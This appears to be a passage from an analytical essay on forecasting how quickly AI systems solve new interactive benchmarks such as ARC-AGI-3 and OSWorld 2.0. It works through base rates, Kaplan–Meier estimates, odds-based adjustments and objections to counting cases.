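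Most of the benchmarks in both studies are question sets on subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Question sets are easy to mark, and every model can answer the same ones under nearly the same conditions. An interactive test needs a working environment and a harness, which makes scores harder to compare. Akhtar and colleagues restricted their study to text and required up-to-date leaderboards with several models, which excludes most tests in which an agent works from screen images. Still, a little over half of Deveci and Ataman's benchmarks had passed 80%, close to the five in ten cases since 2023 that were solved. The agreement may be a coincidence, because it depends on how many new tests each list contains.

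### How fast agents learn within a run

EdgeBench measures interaction directly. It defines learning speed as the points an agent gains in its first two hours on a task. It used 18 tasks on which all models started at about 7 points out of 100, so that differences in prior knowledge mattered less.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which had come out 221 days earlier. That is a doubling about every 74 days. A line fitted through the leading models of the period gives a doubling about every three months. The trend is based on 18 tasks and seven months of data. It also can't last long on this 100-point scale, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

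The researchers also tested whether agents learn from experience or just benefit from more tries. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts, so experience helped. But the gains shrank over time. On the full set, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve, so running the same model longer would probably not take it past 80.

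Learning speed describes one model in one run, whereas the time until an environment is solved also includes the wait for better models and for somebody to try them on it. Faster learning should shorten that wait, but EdgeBench doesn't show by how much.

### What the method would have given for ARC-AGI-3

On 25 March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, systems had solved four of the environments in the table: Pokémon, OSWorld, SWE-bench and Atari. Five others were still unsolved: SWE-bench Pro after 6 months, GVGAI-LLM after 7, Craftax after 25, NetHack after 69 and Minecraft after 81. The three most recent environments didn't exist yet.

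| Cases known on 25 March 2026 | Method | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Kaplan–Meier | 11% | 11% |
| All nine | Constant rate, 4 / 27.5 years | 7% | 14% |
| Six released since 2023 | Kaplan–Meier | 17% | 17% |
| Six released since 2023 | Constant rate, 3 / 7.3 years | 18% | 34% |

The Kaplan–Meier figures don't rise between six and twelve months because Pokémon was the only environment that a system had solved within a year.

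GPT-6 Astra passed 80% after five months, using OpenAI's memory features. On the six-month question, that result gives a 17% forecast a Brier score of 0.69 and a 7% forecast a score of 0.86, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. With the standard harness, the model had reached only 62.7% by early September. If the question counts only standard-harness results and no other system passed 80% before the deadline, the 17% forecast scores 0.03.

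One result can't refute a probability of 17%, since an event with that probability should happen about one time in six. The test is not entirely fair either, because the list of cases was drawn up after the result was known. Still, the usual way of improving a base rate would have made this forecast worse, because the first scores were 0.5% or less and most forecasters would have lowered their estimate on seeing them.

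### A release-day forecast for OSWorld 2.0

Suppose a forecaster had to answer this question on 24 June 2026, the day the tasks were first released: will any system fully complete at least 80% of OSWorld 2.0 within 12 months, using the official tasks and grading and at most 500 steps? The question should also include a rule on whether the harness may run shell commands, as *LongHorizon-Harness* does, and in this example it may.

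By that date, systems had solved four of the environments released since 2023, after 2, 8, 20 and 28 months. Three others were still unsolved 3, 10 and 28 months after release. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that an environment is solved within a year of release is 1 − (6/7 × 4/5) = 31%. Assuming a constant rate instead, four solved environments over a combined 8.25 years is 0.48 per year, which gives a probability of 38%. A starting point of 35%, between the two estimates, is reasonable.

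The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 35% is odds of 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54. The multipliers below are based on judgement.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.54 | 35% |
| First score | 0.8 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Length of tasks | 0.6 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Cost of checking | 0.9 | 0.23 | 19% |
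| Developers' incentive | 1.2 | 0.28 | 22% |

The best system's first score was 20.6%. Reaching 80% means raising the log-odds by 2.7, which would take 13 months at SWE-bench Pro's pace (counting from the 44% without the cost limit), 19 months at OSWorld's, and 23 months at SWE-bench Verified's. All three are longer than a year, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that a low first score can be very misleading, so the reduction is small.

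According to *OSWorld 2.0*, 69.6% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. A system that completed every shorter task would still need to complete 71% of the long ones to reach 80% overall ((80 − 30.4) / 69.6). In June, completion rates fell towards zero as tasks got longer. Full completion also requires passing every checkpoint, and each task has about 27. If failures were independent, a system would have to pass 99.2% of checkpoints to complete 80% of tasks. Real failures cluster in particular tasks, so the true requirement is lower, but it is still demanding.

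Steel.dev lists costs per run from $259 for MiniMax M3 to about $3,870 for Claude Opus 4.7, and the June record cost nearly $8,000. These costs will discourage some independent testers, which could delay a confirmed result, but they won't stop a large developer, since single ARC-AGI-3 runs cost over $18,000.

Developers have a commercial incentive to improve at computer use, since they already sell agents that do office work and report computer-use scores when they launch models. The base rate already includes most of this incentive's effect, because OSWorld and both SWE-bench tests had similar commercial value. The incentive would justify a larger increase if the base rate came from games.

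The forecast is 22%. Five months later, the best score under near-official conditions had risen from 20.6% to 32.0%. If the log-odds of the best score keep rising at that pace, it will reach 80% in spring 2028, almost a year after the deadline.

### Objections to counting cases

**Famous tests are over-represented.** Researchers keep trying systems on well-known environments, while an obscure one can go unsolved because nobody returns to it. If the recent cases also included five forgotten environments that had each gone unsolved for a year, the rate would fall from 0.48 to 5 / 15.3 = 0.33 per year, and the chance of a solution within one year would fall from 38% to 28%.

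Famous environments are also easier for models, which may have learned about them in training. Epoch AI looked for somewhat obscure games for EBR-bench to avoid this. But successes on obscure games, like failures, can go unreported. The home-made adventure game that a model beat after four months would have gone unnoticed if its developer hadn't written about it.

Famous environments are the right comparison for a forecast about OSWorld 2.0, because several companies already report results on it at launch. A forecaster asked about a small academic environment should start with a lower probability, unless somebody has promised to test new models on it.

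**The same few models solved several of the cases.** GPT-6 Astra solved both NetHack and ARC-AGI-3, so the eight solutions provide less information than eight independent events would. This makes the confidence interval too narrow, though it doesn't necessarily raise or lower the base rate.

A statistical model from Epoch AI helps explain such clusters. It assigns every AI model a single capability number and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An AI model's score stays near zero while its capability is well below the benchmark's difficulty, then rises quickly once the two are close. One unusually capable AI model can therefore pass several thresholds at once, however long each test has been public. The single capability number is a simplification, as Epoch AI acknowledges, since an AI model can be good at code and bad at reading screens.

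Anyone forecasting several environments should consider that the same model may solve more than one of them. For two environments that each have a 35% chance of being solved within a year, the chance that both are solved is about 12% if the outcomes are independent and 35% if they depend entirely on the same model.

**Old cases are misleading if the rate is rising.** The evidence for a rising rate is fairly strong. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Grouping the 13 cases by calendar year instead of by release date shows a much larger change:

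- Before 2026, systems solved three environments in 26.6 environment-years, a rate of 0.11 per year.
- From January to November 2026, they solved five in 5.0 environment-years, a rate of 1.0 per year.

At the 2026 rate, the chance of a solution within a year is 63%. NetHack and Minecraft may inflate this figure, since both attract attention now partly because systems beat them in 2026. Without them, the chance is still 57%, but that estimate is based on only three solutions.

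Using only recent calendar time would have improved the result of the ARC-AGI-3 test only slightly. In the 12 months before its release, systems solved three environments in 5.8 environment-years, which implies a 23% chance of a solution within six months and 40% within twelve. For OSWorld 2.0, the rate from January to June 2026 gives a starting point of 58% instead of 35%, which the same adjustments lower to 41% instead of 22%.

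Extrapolating the increase in the hazard rate is much riskier. If the rate started at 0.48 per year and doubled every three months, like EdgeBench's learning speed, the chance of a solution within a year would be 93%. Nothing in the cases shows that the hazard rate rises with learning speed, and OSWorld 2.0's slow first five months are evidence against such a steep rise. A forecaster who expects faster progress has good reason to raise the estimate from 22% towards 41%, but not close to 93%.
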